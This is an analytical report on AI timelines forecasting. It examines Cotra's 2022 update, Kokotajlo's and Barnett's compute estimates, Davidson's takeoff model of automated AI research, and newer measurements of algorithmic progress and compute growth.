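Cotra's probability that transformative AI would arrive by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%, which triples the odds. She treated this as if she had seen evidence three times as likely in a world where it arrives by then as in one where it doesn't. But some of the increase came from lowering the bar for what counts as transformative AI, so the actual evidence must have been weaker.

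Her reasons were of several kinds:

| Reason | Kind of reason | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research is enough | Change of definition | The milestone |
| Efficient learning of new skills can wait | Judgement that follows from the new definition | Lower requirement |
| A scaled-up language model might be enough | Judgement | Lower requirement |
| Investment and early AI help speed up research | Better model of progress | Faster approach |
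| A dollar bought nearly ten times as much compute in 2020 as she had assumed | Corrected input | Faster approach |
| Deep learning kept improving with scale | Evidence | More confidence in the method |
| Some benchmark scores rose faster than forecasters expected | Evidence | Earlier dates, by an uncertain amount |
| Larger models need more data than she had assumed | Evidence | Higher requirement |
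| Language models had few valuable commercial uses | Evidence | Later dates |

Cotra listed her reasons for earlier dates roughly in order of importance, with the lower bar first and the two pieces of evidence near the end. She thought the continued success of scaling justified only a modest update, because she had already given it an 80% chance of working.

Of the changes that moved the date from 2050 to 2040, the corrected price of compute is the easiest to convert into years. Effective compute grew by roughly 0.4 OOMs a year in her 2020 projection, so a one-time gain of nearly one OOM brings the date forward by about two and a half years. That is a quarter of the move, and it doesn't depend on what AI must be able to do. The other three quarters are harder to divide because the lower bar, the shorter horizons and the faster research all affect one another.

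Readers found the shape of Cotra's new distribution odd. One calculated that it implied the probability of transformative AI would rise by 3.75 percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040, but by only one point a year in the 2040s. Cotra replied that spending on training was growing quickly from a low base and couldn't keep up that pace, so later years would add less compute. She wasn't sure of the details and called the numbers volatile. She also worried about her social circle, where she constantly heard that her dates were too late and almost never that they were too early, although most people outside it would probably have said the opposite.

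### Lower requirements for the same milestone

Daniel Kokotajlo had already arrived at a much lower compute requirement without changing the milestone. When he wrote a story in 2021 about the coming years, he had in mind Cotra's framework with a median of 3e29 FLOP instead of her roughly 1e35.

His argument is in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021). He imagined that in 2016 every computer became a trillion times faster, with memory and bandwidth to match, so that a project like AlphaStar could use 1e35 FLOP instead of 1e23. Would transformative AI then have arrived by the end of 2020? He described five projects that people might have tried:

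- A game-playing model the size of a human brain, trained on the roughly 30,000 games in an online store and on the text of the internet.
- A language model with 1e17 parameters, organised into "bureaucracies" of many copies that divide up tasks, with repeated selection of the bureaucracies that perform best.
- A simulation of evolution that selects for intelligence. Cotra's figure for evolution was 1e41 FLOP, so this project would have to be a million times more efficient.
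- Automated engineering, in which a program generates designs and tests them in more detailed simulations, which use a million times as much compute as engineers normally spend.
- Simulated brains, each based on a rough scan and run for a year at 1e17 FLOP/s, with 100,000 brains in each of 100,000 generations.

Kokotajlo thought each of the five would probably work. He put the probability of transformative AI in this scenario at 90%, and said he would have put it at 99% if he had not allowed for unknown problems and other people's disagreement. Cotra's distribution implied about 50%. Kokotajlo estimated that a reader who answered 80% should make Cotra's median date about ten years earlier, around 2040.

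The thought experiment supports a lower median but doesn't determine the figure of 3e29. If 90% of the probability lies below 1e35, the median could be 1e33 or 1e29, depending on how widely the probability is spread. Two numbers in the essay are close to 3e29. Kokotajlo cites an estimate that a language model the size of a human brain would reach human level at predicting text with about 1e30 FLOP, and he thought his game-playing model would match AlphaStar with at most the same amount. Someone who expects a brain-sized model with short-horizon training to be transformative would naturally put the median near these numbers.

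One critic objected that the numbers in the five projects sound enormous but have no known relation to results. Fifty thousand generations of selection, for example, might be far more than enough or far too few. The objection seems right, and it means the 90% mostly reflects Kokotajlo's intuition. Kokotajlo later listed ways in which 12 extra orders of magnitude of compute might not be enough, beginning with the possibility that larger models stop improving at the expected rate.

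Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to base compute estimates on measurements of language models rather than on the brain. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) describes the method, which rests on a test of imitation. An expert judge reads a text that came either from a person or from a model trained to imitate people, and tries to tell which. The better the model predicts human text, the more the judge has to read to decide. If the judge can't tell them apart over the length of an entire task, the model can do the task about as well as a person. For example, if a chess grandmaster needs 250 moves to recognise that an opponent is a machine, and most games end within 100, the machine is in effect playing at grandmaster level.

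Scaling laws connect this test to compute. They describe how a model's prediction error falls as training compute rises, and part of the error always remains because human writing isn't fully predictable. The judge can detect the model only by the excess above that minimum, and the amount of text the judge must read is roughly inversely proportional to the excess. With the constants that DeepMind published in 2022, ten times more compute reduces the excess by about 30%. Passing the test on a text ten times longer therefore takes about 6.5 OOMs more compute.

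In *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* (2023), Barnett used this reasoning to estimate a central range of 1e30 to 1e35 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and a hard upper bound of about 1e40. Using DeepMind's constants, the text at the top of the central range is only about six times longer than the text at the bottom, so small changes in what the judge must accept change the compute estimate by orders of magnitude. A reader who entered the two ends of the range in Davidson's takeoff model got dates of 2029 and 2044.

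Barnett and Besiroglu present the method as a way to find an upper bound, because a model might do a job well without imitating a person so closely. The bound still depends on extending the scaling laws far beyond any model that existed, and on having enough data of the right kind. In a later discussion of *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future*, Barnett gave his own central estimate of about 1e32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. If algorithmic efficiency triples in a year, this equals 3e32 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, exactly the middle of his earlier range.

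### How much of the drop was an easier milestone?

In Davidson's takeoff model, AI that can do all cognitive tasks requires 1e36 FLOP by default. The table compares this with the other figures. Barnett's range depends on whether algorithmic efficiency doubled every two and a half years or tripled every year between 2020 and 2022. The last row is only an illustration, calculated from Cotra's 2020 formula with a horizon of one second.

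| Estimate | Milestone | Central requirement, in 2020 algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's default | All cognitive tasks | 1e36 FLOP |
| Cotra, 2020 | Transformative AI | about 1e35 FLOP |
| Barnett, middle of range | Transformative AI | 5e32 to 3e33 FLOP |
| Kokotajlo | Transformative AI | 3e29 FLOP |
| Cotra's formula, one-second horizon | Automated AI research | 1e30 FLOP |

Kokotajlo's figure is 6.5 orders of magnitude below 1e36, and Barnett's is about three below it. Neither had switched his target to automated research, so these reductions reflect different views of what broad automation requires. A commenter in the same discussion complained that Barnett was neglecting the easier milestone of automating machine-learning research, because superintelligence might arrive before the economy is automated.

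The easier milestone contributed to Cotra's update. She gave that update mostly in dates, but her 2020 formula gives a rough idea of the milestone's effect in FLOP. With a brain-sized model and 1e14 training samples, a horizon of 8.8 hours, the middle of her medium-horizon class, requires about 3e34 FLOP. A horizon of one second requires 1e30 FLOP, which is 4.5 OOMs less. If automating research also needs only a tenth of the model size, the requirement falls by another 1.8 OOMs, to about 1.6e28 FLOP.

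The full reduction applies only for forecasters who believe that transformative AI needs long-horizon training and AI research doesn't. Kokotajlo already believed that short-horizon training might be enough for transformative AI, so switching to the easier target would lower his estimate much less, perhaps only by the part that comes from a smaller model. Subtracting Cotra's 4.5 OOMs from Kokotajlo's 3e29 would therefore count the shorter horizon twice.

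## What did the 2023 takeoff model require for research automation?

In Davidson's 2023 model, AI takes over AI research task by task rather than all at once, and each task has its own compute requirement. Davidson's best guess was that, with 2020 algorithms, AI would need 1e36 FLOP to do all cognitive tasks and 1e32 FLOP to do 20% of them. He called the ratio between these two requirements, 10,000 (four orders of magnitude), the effective FLOP gap. He set slightly lower requirements for research tasks.

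The percentages weight each task by how much people earned from it in 2020. AI counts as able to do a task only if using it would be profitable and companies could reorganise their work around it within a year. About half of the world's annual output of $100 trillion goes to workers, so AI that automated 20% of cognitive tasks would add roughly $10 trillion a year. Davidson called the period between 20% and 100% automation "takeoff", and mainly wanted to estimate how long it would last.

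### The requirement for research tasks

Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* arrives at 1e36 by raising Cotra's median of 1e35 for transformative AI by one order of magnitude, because AI that can do every cognitive task seemed harder to build. For his simulations, he moved her whole distribution up by one order of magnitude and cut from 10% to 4% the chance that training would need more compute than evolution did. Otherwise, his estimate uses the same evidence as hers.

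To get the requirement for other shares of tasks, the model's code divides the gap into seven equal steps on a logarithmic scale. With a gap of four OOMs, each step is a factor of about 3.7. AI can do half of all tasks four steps below the top and 20% seven steps below. Steps of the same size continue down to the point where AI can do nothing of economic value. Between the listed points, the code interpolates linearly between the exponents.

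| Share of cognitive tasks | Steps below the top | Requirement, in 2020 algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1e36 FLOP |
| 50% | 4 | 5e33 FLOP |
| 20% | 7 | 1e32 FLOP |
| 10% | 8.5 | 1.4e31 FLOP |
| 5% | 9.5 | 4e30 FLOP |
| 0% | 10.5 | 1e30 FLOP |

As an example of the effect of lower requirements for research, Davidson says that AI may already automate 40% of research and development by the time it can automate 20% of the economy. In the table, automating 40% of tasks would normally take about 1.4e33 FLOP, so the example implies that research tasks need about 14 times less compute than other tasks. Full automation of AI research would then take about 7e34 FLOP. If research tasks need only three times less compute, full automation would take about 3e35 FLOP, and AI would automate 28% of research by the time it automates 20% of the economy.

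Either way, the easier milestone lowers the requirement by roughly one OOM or less. Switching to short-horizon training lowers the result of Cotra's formula by much more, 4.5 OOMs. Davidson did not assume that short-horizon training would be enough for all research tasks.

### Evidence for the size of the gap

Nobody had trained an AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks, so Davidson estimated the gap indirectly. The *Takeoff speeds report* lists eight considerations and weights them from 1 to 5.

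| Evidence | Gap it suggests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Total requirement for all tasks | Sets an upper limit | 5 |
| Weakness of the AI of 2022 | Lowers the upper limit | 3 |
| Differences in difficulty between kinds of task | About 5 OOMs | 4 |
| Improvement with compute at one kind of task | About 5 OOMs | 3 |
| Difficulty of automating part of a job | Smaller | 4 |
| Brain size and IQ among humans | 2 to 3 OOMs | 3 |
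| Brain size and ability among animals | About 3 OOMs | 2 |
| Differences in horizon length | More than 5 OOMs | 2 |

The largest training run by mid-2022 had used about 3e24 FLOP, so if automating all tasks takes 1e36 FLOP, the gap between the compute needed for 20% of tasks and for all tasks is less than 12 orders of magnitude. Davidson also doubted that 1e27 FLOP would be enough for 20% of tasks, which lowers the upper limit to nine.

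The best-known argument for a small gap compares chimpanzees with humans. A human brain has about three times the computing power of a chimpanzee's, and Davidson allowed for another factor of three from better "software", for a total of about ten. A model ten times larger takes about 100 times the training compute if its training data grows along with its size, or ten times if the learning period stays the same, as it roughly does between chimpanzees and humans. So if the difference between a chimpanzee and a human is enough to go from 20% of tasks to all of them, the gap is one or two orders of magnitude.

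The comparison within humans gives a similar estimate. Davidson estimated from studies of brain volume that a 10% larger brain adds about 4.5 IQ points. A tenfold increase equals about 24 successive 10% increases, which would add about 110 points and take someone from an IQ of 45 to 155. If training data grows in proportion, this corresponds to two orders of magnitude of training compute. The calculation extends a weak correlation far beyond the range of human brain sizes, and Davidson called the extrapolation heroic.

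Both brain comparisons also treat intelligence as a single scale, but machines have very uneven abilities. A calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which someone with an IQ of 45 can't do. AI has a comparative advantage at tasks that have plenty of training data, resemble predicting the next word, or have answers that are easy to check, so it could do a fifth of all work long before it could do the rest. This seems a strong reason to reject the smallest gaps.

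Davidson used language-model benchmarks to estimate how uneven the abilities might be. The researcher Lukas Finnveden had extrapolated the scores of GPT models to larger training runs and found that scores on the easiest benchmark would pass 90% about four or five OOMs before scores on the hardest. Davidson reduced this gap to three OOMs, partly because better training methods get more improvement from each OOM. He then added two because work in the economy varies more in difficulty than benchmarks, which researchers choose to be hard but not impossible for current models.

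The type of training can matter just as much. AlphaStar, the StarCraft program, had about as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-1 but took 2e23 FLOP to train, compared with 1e19 for GPT-1. If some jobs require training like AlphaStar's and others don't, the training compute needed to automate them could differ by more than four orders of magnitude.

However, partial automation may be awkward, which suggests a smaller gap. For example, if an AI can write a presentation only from a plan in a particular format, preparing the plan may take an office as much work as the AI saves. Companies might then automate very little until AI could do nearly the whole job, so the 20% milestone would come shortly before full automation.

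Davidson estimated a gap of four orders of magnitude (OOMs) and considered anything from one to eight plausible. He would guess a smaller gap of two to three OOMs if all tasks took only 1e30 FLOP, and a larger one of five to six if they took 1e38 or more.

### The research feedback loop

The rest of the model estimates how quickly effective compute crosses the gap. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, its core is three production functions, which are equations that calculate output from inputs. One covers goods and services, one hardware research and one software research. Each combines human labour, AI labour and capital such as machinery, except that the software research function uses compute for running experiments instead of capital.

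The simulation repeats the same steps for each short period:

1. It calculates the effective compute of the largest training run from software quality, chip prices and spending.
2. From that figure it works out which tasks AI can do, and whether there is enough computing power to run the AI in place of the people doing them.
3. It adds the AI labour to the human labour in research and production.
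4. It calculates the resulting improvement in software and chips and the growth in spending, which together determine the next training run.

Davidson used semi-endogenous growth theory to model the link between research and progress. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE*, which introduces a later model of the same family, the theory explains economic growth as the result of research that produces scientific advances. In this theory, new ideas also become harder to find, so steady progress requires a growing research effort.

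Davidson fitted the theory to past data and found that each doubling of cumulative software research gave 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. If the field has done 100 units of research so far, the next three doublings of efficiency would take about 74, 129 and 225 more units, respectively. Hardware had much better returns, with about five doublings of FLOP per dollar for each doubling of cumulative research. Starting from the same 100 units, its next three doublings would take about 15, 17 and 20 more units.

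Investment speeds up at "wake up", Davidson's term for the point when companies and governments recognise what AI is worth. He placed it where AI can automate 6% of cognitive tasks, which takes about 5e30 FLOP in his best guess. From then on, the share of the world's AI chips used in the largest run triples each year until it reaches a ceiling, and global spending on chips doubles every three years. The *Takeoff speeds report* bases the spending figure partly on the Second World War, when munitions output in the countries Davidson looked at mostly grew by 20% to 45% a year. He expected chip production to be harder to scale up because its supply chain is more complicated.

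In the model, if AI does a share x of research tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, and research speeds up by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x). The speedup can be larger if AI labour becomes abundant, but the remaining human tasks limit the gain. With Davidson's guess for the strength of this bottleneck, the maximum speedup is 1/(1 − x)³.

| Share of research tasks automated | Minimum speed-up | Maximum speed-up |
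|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |

These figures cover only the immediate effects, which shrink over time because faster research uses up the easier discoveries sooner. They also leave out the limits set by laboratory equipment and compute for experiments.

In the full model, crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude takes about 12 years with human investment alone and about five years with the help of AI.

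Once AI does all the research, the loop can become self-sustaining. Doubling the efficiency of software lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, and the next doubling requires only 74% more research than the last, so it comes sooner. Davidson thought it more likely than not that progress would keep accelerating until total AI output had grown by several orders of magnitude. Slow experiments or training runs that last for months could prevent this acceleration.

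### How the date moved while the requirement stood still

Under this model, an AI company reaches 1e36 effective FLOP earlier because less capable AI helps it get there. Davidson compared the dates from single runs of his model with Cotra's:

| Requirement for all cognitive tasks | Effective FLOP gap | Cotra's framework | Davidson's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e33 FLOP | 3 OOMs | 2043 | 2038 |
| 1e36 FLOP | 4 OOMs | 2050 | 2044 |
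| 1e39 FLOP | 6 OOMs | 2062 | 2050 |

(Cotra's dates are for transformative AI, which is a lower bar, so the real difference is somewhat larger than the table shows.)

In the middle row, help from partly capable AI brings the date forward by about six years, and faster growth in spending brings it forward by about two. Other changes in the model push it back a little.

A wider gap makes full automation come sooner if the total requirement stays the same. AI can do 20% of tasks at 1e32 FLOP if the gap is four OOMs, but not until 1e34 FLOP if the gap is two. AI contributes little to research before it reaches that level, so a wider gap gives it more time to help.

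Davidson also ran 10,000 simulations, each with inputs drawn at random from his ranges, then repeated them with a median requirement of 1e31 FLOP instead of 1e36.

| | Median requirement 1e36 | Median requirement 1e31 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of full automation by | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance by | 2043 | 2033 |
| 80% chance by | 2070 | 2044 |
| Median takeoff, all cognitive tasks | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
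| Median takeoff, research tasks | 4.3 years | 3.7 years |

Lowering the compute requirement by five orders of magnitude moves the median date about ten years earlier, or two years per order of magnitude. Kokotajlo's estimate of 3e29 FLOP would make it earlier still. The takeoff for research tasks lasts longer because it starts earlier, when AI can do 20% of research.

A lower requirement also leaves a smaller compute gap to cross during takeoff. If the largest training run still uses only a small share of the world's chips, a company can cross much of that gap by buying more chips. The *Takeoff speeds report* describes a scenario in which one buyer takes most of a year's output from a leading chip company and trains a model with 100 times more compute than any before it. But Davidson warned that if the requirement is below about 1e28 FLOP, there might be too little computing power to run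 enough copies of the AI to speed up research much.

Davidson's best guess implied that there would be plenty of chips to run the AI once it was trained. According to a reply in *Have you considered the quantity of inference silicon required?*, a discussion of the chips needed to run the AI, training it under the model's default settings takes about 13 orders of magnitude more compute than running one copy for a human working year. Davidson calculated that the compute available by the time of a 1e36 FLOP training run could run about 10 trillion copies.

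A developer could use this spare computing power to make up for a smaller training run. OpenAI had found that generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and picking the best one improved results as much as making the model 30 times larger. In Davidson's example, a developer trains a model with 1e34 FLOP, a hundredth of the full requirement, and gives it 100 times the usual computing power for each task. He thought this could reduce the training run needed for full automation by one to three OOMs, possibly more, and that it would bring his best-guess date forward by about five years. The size of the effect was a guess, since the maths result didn't show that longer thinking could replace training in every kind of work.

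The trade-off probably also explains why people quote different dates for the model. The median of the 10,000 simulations is 2043, and the single run with Davidson's best guesses gives 2044. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, which accompanies a development version of the website, gives a median of 2045. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, a 2025 rerun with faster growth in compute and algorithms, gives the original date as about 2040. That date probably comes from the online version introduced in Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. The online version's default settings include the trade-off, and taking five years off the 2044 run gives 2039.

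### Criticism of the model

One critic went through the code and found an odd result in the steps between 0% and 100%. Raising the compute requirement for the hardest tasks can lower it for the easiest ones. Suppose a forecaster raises the requirement for the hardest tasks from 1e36 to 1e39 FLOP, but still thinks that 20% of tasks need 1e32. The gap is now seven OOMs, so each of the seven steps grows to a full OOM, including those below 20%. The requirement for 5% of tasks then falls from about 4e30 to 3e29 FLOP, and investors in the model wake up about two and a half years earlier.

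Davidson replied that if tasks above 20% are close together in difficulty, tasks below 20% probably are too. That is a sensible default for a forecaster with no other information, but not for one who has learned something only about the hardest tasks. For such cases, the critic wrote an alternative formula that leaves the lower thresholds unchanged. The default also conflicts with Davidson's own expectation that the distance from about 1% to 20% is at least as large as the distance from 20% to 100%. In the code, the first distance is about half the second. If his expectation is right, AI would start helping with research at an even lower level of compute than in the code.

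The same critic challenged the conclusion that, for a given requirement, a slower takeoff means earlier full automation. The conclusion holds if only the gap changes, but whatever makes takeoff slow may also make early AI less useful. If people and AI find it hard to divide work between them, for example, the last tasks will take longer to automate, and automating the first ones will speed up research less. The critic widened the gap to seven OOMs, strengthened the bottleneck from human tasks and removed the trade-off between training and running time. The stronger bottleneck reduces the maximum speed-up at 50% automation from 8 times to about 3.5 times. With all three changes, full automation came later than in Davidson's best guess, although the requirement was still 1e36.

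This objection matters more than the one about the code, because most of the improvement on Cotra's date comes from the help that partly capable AI gives to research. Davidson had some evidence from economics about how strongly unautomated tasks hold back the rest, but considered it only weakly relevant. He couldn't check the figure directly because no company had yet automated half of its AI research.

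Another problem is that automation may create tasks that didn't exist in 2020 and that AI can't do. Davidson suggested that users could allow for this by including the new tasks in the total requirement and making the bottleneck stronger. The critic answered that the requirement would then depend on which tasks exist by the time AI arrives, and therefore on the course of events the model is supposed to predict.

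Davidson lengthened his estimate of takeoff by about 30% because the model ignores delays in putting AI to use, moving workers to other tasks and gathering training data. He also added about ten percentage points to the chance that takeoff lasts less than a year, because abilities might improve in a sudden jump. His final median estimate for the time from 20% to 100% automation of research tasks was five years. The *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023* gives five arguments for moving his median dates later, and Davidson encouraged its author to publish them.

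## How much changed when growth in compute and algorithms was measured again?

Cotra and Davidson both had to assume how fast effective compute would grow, and in 2020 the algorithmic part of that growth was largely a guess. Later measurements were much higher. In February 2025, a rerun of Davidson's model with the new growth rates and a lower compute requirement moved the predicted date of full automation from 2040 to 2028. The lower requirement on its own moved the date more than the faster growth did.

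### The rate Cotra used

Cotra's main source on algorithmic progress was *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They rebuilt six leading image classifiers from 2012 to 2019, trained each one until it matched AlexNet, the best classifier of 2012, and counted the FLOP used. The 2019 model needed about 44 times fewer FLOP than AlexNet. At that rate, the compute needed halved every 16 months, so efficiency rose 1.7 times a year.

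Hernandez and Brown also reported that the time commercial software took to solve a standard set of optimisation problems on fixed hardware had halved about every 13 months for 21 years. Cotra's only other source was a 2013 survey of six areas of computing, which Paul Christiano summarised for her as showing halving times of 13 to 36 months. She assumed a slower pace for a transformative model, with a halving every 2 to 3.5 years, or a gain of 1.2 to 1.4 times a year.

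She assumed slower algorithmic progress partly because researchers can work directly on a narrow test. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, she also said a transformative model might need separate advances in vision, language and motor control before the compute needed to train it halved. She had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model, and said there was "massive room for judgment" in the adjustment.

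There were also reasons to adjust the other way. Kokotajlo pointed out that a test of how little compute new models need to match old ones misses abilities that the old ones lacked. Matching AlexNet was also an easy target by 2019, and according to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that the apparent rate of algorithmic progress differs by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks.

Most of the error came from the figure for image classifiers that Cotra started with, not from her adjustment to it. Over five years, her adjusted rate, a halving every 2.5 years, gives a gain of 4 times, and the unadjusted rate, a halving every 16 months, gives 13 times. A rate of 3 times a year, close to what Epoch AI later measured for language models, gives 243 times. The first and last figures are 1.8 OOMs apart, and her adjustment explains only about half an OOM of that.

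### Measuring language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected published results for about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a scaling law for the loss, which is a model's error in predicting text:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants the researchers fit to the results. They represent better algorithms by treating each parameter and each piece of data as more effective every year. If parameters become 1.5 times as effective in a year and data 1.8 times, effective compute grows by a factor of 2.7, because training compute is roughly proportional to N × D.

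"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months, a gain of 2.7 times a year. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 months (6.3 times a year) to 14.3 months (1.8 times a year). Epoch AI, where most of the team worked, rounds the rate to 3 times a year. Two members of the team, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, had already measured progress in image classifiers again in 2022 and found a halving every nine months, compared with the earlier estimate of 16.

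The method has trouble separating the effects of algorithms and scale, since developers improved their algorithms and enlarged their models at the same time. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies that the compute needed fell by a factor of about 22,000, but Ho and colleagues found no reduction as large as 10,000-fold in their data. They also couldn't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training data. They measured only pre-training, so their estimate excludes techniques applied afterwards, such as fine-tuning.

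### Why the newer estimates disagree

Anson Ho also led a second study, based on benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. A model's predicted score on a benchmark depends on the difference between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, so researchers can compare models that never took the same test. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method. To find the rate of algorithmic progress, they wrote

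capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

where k is the benefit from extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because models within a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same improvement from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply it by exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

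This estimate is fragile because k comes from only four models in each family. The LLaMA 2 models give a k of 0.20 and algorithmic progress of 4× a year, while the LLaMA 3.1 models give 0.12 and 20× a year. A lower k means extra compute helps less, so algorithms must explain more of the improvement. The full range is 1× to 50× a year, which includes the earlier estimate of 3×. The two studies also measure different things, because benchmark scores reflect improvements made after pre-training, including those in reasoning models.

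The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has a much higher estimate for what it calls catch-up progress. It estimates that the compute needed to match what an earlier model could do falls by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. Developers catching up can copy methods that others have shown to work, and can even train on a stronger model's output. Forecasting automated AI research requires the rate of progress at the frontier, where nobody has a finished model to copy.

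In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) question whether a single yearly rate exists. They trained small language models with and without the main improvements of the past decade. Together, the improvements they tested made training 7.9 times more efficient at that scale, compared with the 21.7 times expected from multiplying their separate gains.

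Most of the historical gain from better algorithms seems to appear only at larger scales. The transformer, the network design behind all the large language models in this report, replaced an older design called the LSTM after 2017, and its advantage grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that advantage at about 77 times at 2017 compute levels and 352 times at 2023 levels. DeepMind's 2022 finding about how to divide compute between parameters and data multiplies the gain by 3.7, and everything else they counted multiplies it by 2.6. The total for 2012 to 2023 is about 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and DeepMind's finding account for 88% of that total.

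If they are right, much of what looks like a steady flow of discoveries came from developers using more compute with a few good ideas. The measured rate also depends on the older design used as the baseline. In their example, a series of ever larger transformers uses mixture of experts, a technique that runs only part of the network for each input. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it doesn't grow relative to ordinary transformers, because it is always twice theirs.

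This affects any compute requirement stated in terms of 2020 algorithms. GPT-3 was already a transformer, so the baseline includes the gain from switching from LSTMs. The remaining factors, 3.7 and 2.6, multiply to a gain of about 10 times by 2023, compared with 27 times at a rate of 3 times a year. Better training data, which the researchers left out of their total, might add a factor of up to three and close the gap.

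Their own figures depend on a long extrapolation, from transformers with at most 29 million parameters to training runs of 1.3e22 FLOP. But the basic worry seems sound. Davidson multiplies software by physical compute as if the two were independent. If large algorithmic gains appear only at large scale, a slowdown in compute would slow algorithmic progress too.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year |
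|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Assumption for a transformative model | 1.2 to 1.4 times |
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | Image classifiers | 1.7 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | Sum of known improvements to language models | 2.1 times |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Prediction of text | 2.7 times (1.8 to 6.3) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmark scores at the frontier | 6 times (1 to 50) |
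| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Catching up with earlier models | 16 to 60 times |

### One model at three rates

For a model trained in mid-2025 with 5e26 physical FLOP, about as much as Grok 4, effective compute measured in 2020 algorithms depends heavily on which rate of algorithmic progress is right.

| Algorithmic efficiency | Gain over five years | Effective compute, in 2020 algorithms |
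|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 2.5 years | 4 times | 2e27 FLOP |
| Triples every year | 243 times | 1.2e29 FLOP |
| Grows sixfold every year | 7,776 times | 3.9e30 FLOP |

At the slowest rate, the model falls short of even Cotra's lifetime anchor, which has a median of 1e28 FLOP. At the middle rate, it passes that anchor but is still two orders of magnitude below the short-horizon anchor. At the fastest rate, it is less than half an order of magnitude below the short-horizon anchor.

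In Davidson's model, AI can do nothing of economic value until about 1e30 FLOP and can do 5% of cognitive tasks at about 4e30. If algorithms became 3 times as efficient each year, the model implies that AI was still economically useless in mid-2025, which is hard to believe because programmers were paying to use it. If they became 6 times as efficient each year, AI could do about 5% of tasks by then. So either algorithms improved by more than 3 times a year, or Davidson's lowest thresholds were too high.

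### Spending and chip prices

Physical compute also grew quickly. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that it grew 4.1 times a year for notable AI models, and Epoch AI finds growth of about 5 times a year for frontier language models since 2020. Cotra's forecast for the compute level in 2025 was good, but after 2025 she expected spending to double every two years and the price of compute to halve every 2.5 years, which would increase compute by a factor of only about 1.9 a year.

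The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were further off. Hadshar compares their median forecasts with Cotra's inputs:

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8e18 in 2025 (revised in 2022) | 7e17 in 2024 |
| Price of compute halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Spending doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
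| Compute requirement halves every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Resulting median for transformative AI | 2050 | about 2090 |

(The 2.5 years for Cotra's spending is a little slower than the two years she assumed up to 2040.)

Some of these differences come from the tournament's questions. The tournament asked for the retail price of chips, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get. Its question about algorithms covered only image classifiers, and only up to 2030. Other differences come from forecasters' mistakes. Hadshar quotes one team's notes, in which a forecaster complains that five of the eight members had used outdated price data and so predicted future prices worse than those already available.

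The superforecasters' estimate of algorithmic progress was closer than Cotra's to later measurements, but their median date was still 40 years after hers. Their forecasts imply a largest run of about 2.5e25 FLOP in 2024, compared with 3.8e27 in 2025 on Cotra's inputs, so they started more than two orders of magnitude behind. Faster algorithms couldn't close this gap, because Cotra's model limits the total gain from algorithms to between 100 and 100,000 times, depending on the anchor. If the limit is 1,000 times, halving the compute needed every 1.6 years reaches it in 16 years. After that, compute grows by a factor of only 1.3 a year under their spending and price forecasts.

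The tournament didn't ask about the compute requirement, so the calculation keeps Cotra's. The superforecasters probably wouldn't have accepted her model. With their inputs, her model gives about a 35% chance that enough compute for transformative AI is available by 2070, but when asked directly about transformative AI by then, they gave a median of 3.75%. The direct question defined transformative AI narrowly, as annual world economic growth of more than 15%.

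### The rerun of February 2025

John Crox, whose results Scott Alexander uses in Astral Codex Ten, put Epoch's measured growth rates into the online version of Davidson's model. He then lowered the compute requirement. Because he reported the effect of each change alone, it is possible to separate them:

| Growth in effective compute | Requirement of 1e36 FLOP | Requirement of 2e32 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
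| Original, about 2.5 times a year | 2040 | 2032 |
| Epoch's, about 12 times a year | late 2034 | late 2028 |

The faster growth alone brings full automation forward by between five and six years, and the lower requirement alone brings it forward by eight. Their combined effect is less than the sum of the two, because a lower requirement saves fewer years when growth is faster.

Such a large change in the growth rate saves only five or six years, partly because the model caps the largest training run at 10% of the world's AI chips. With the original settings, the run reaches that cap around 2029, and growth in physical compute then drops to about 25% a year. Crox made the share grow faster but apparently left the cap unchanged, so the run should simply reach it sooner.

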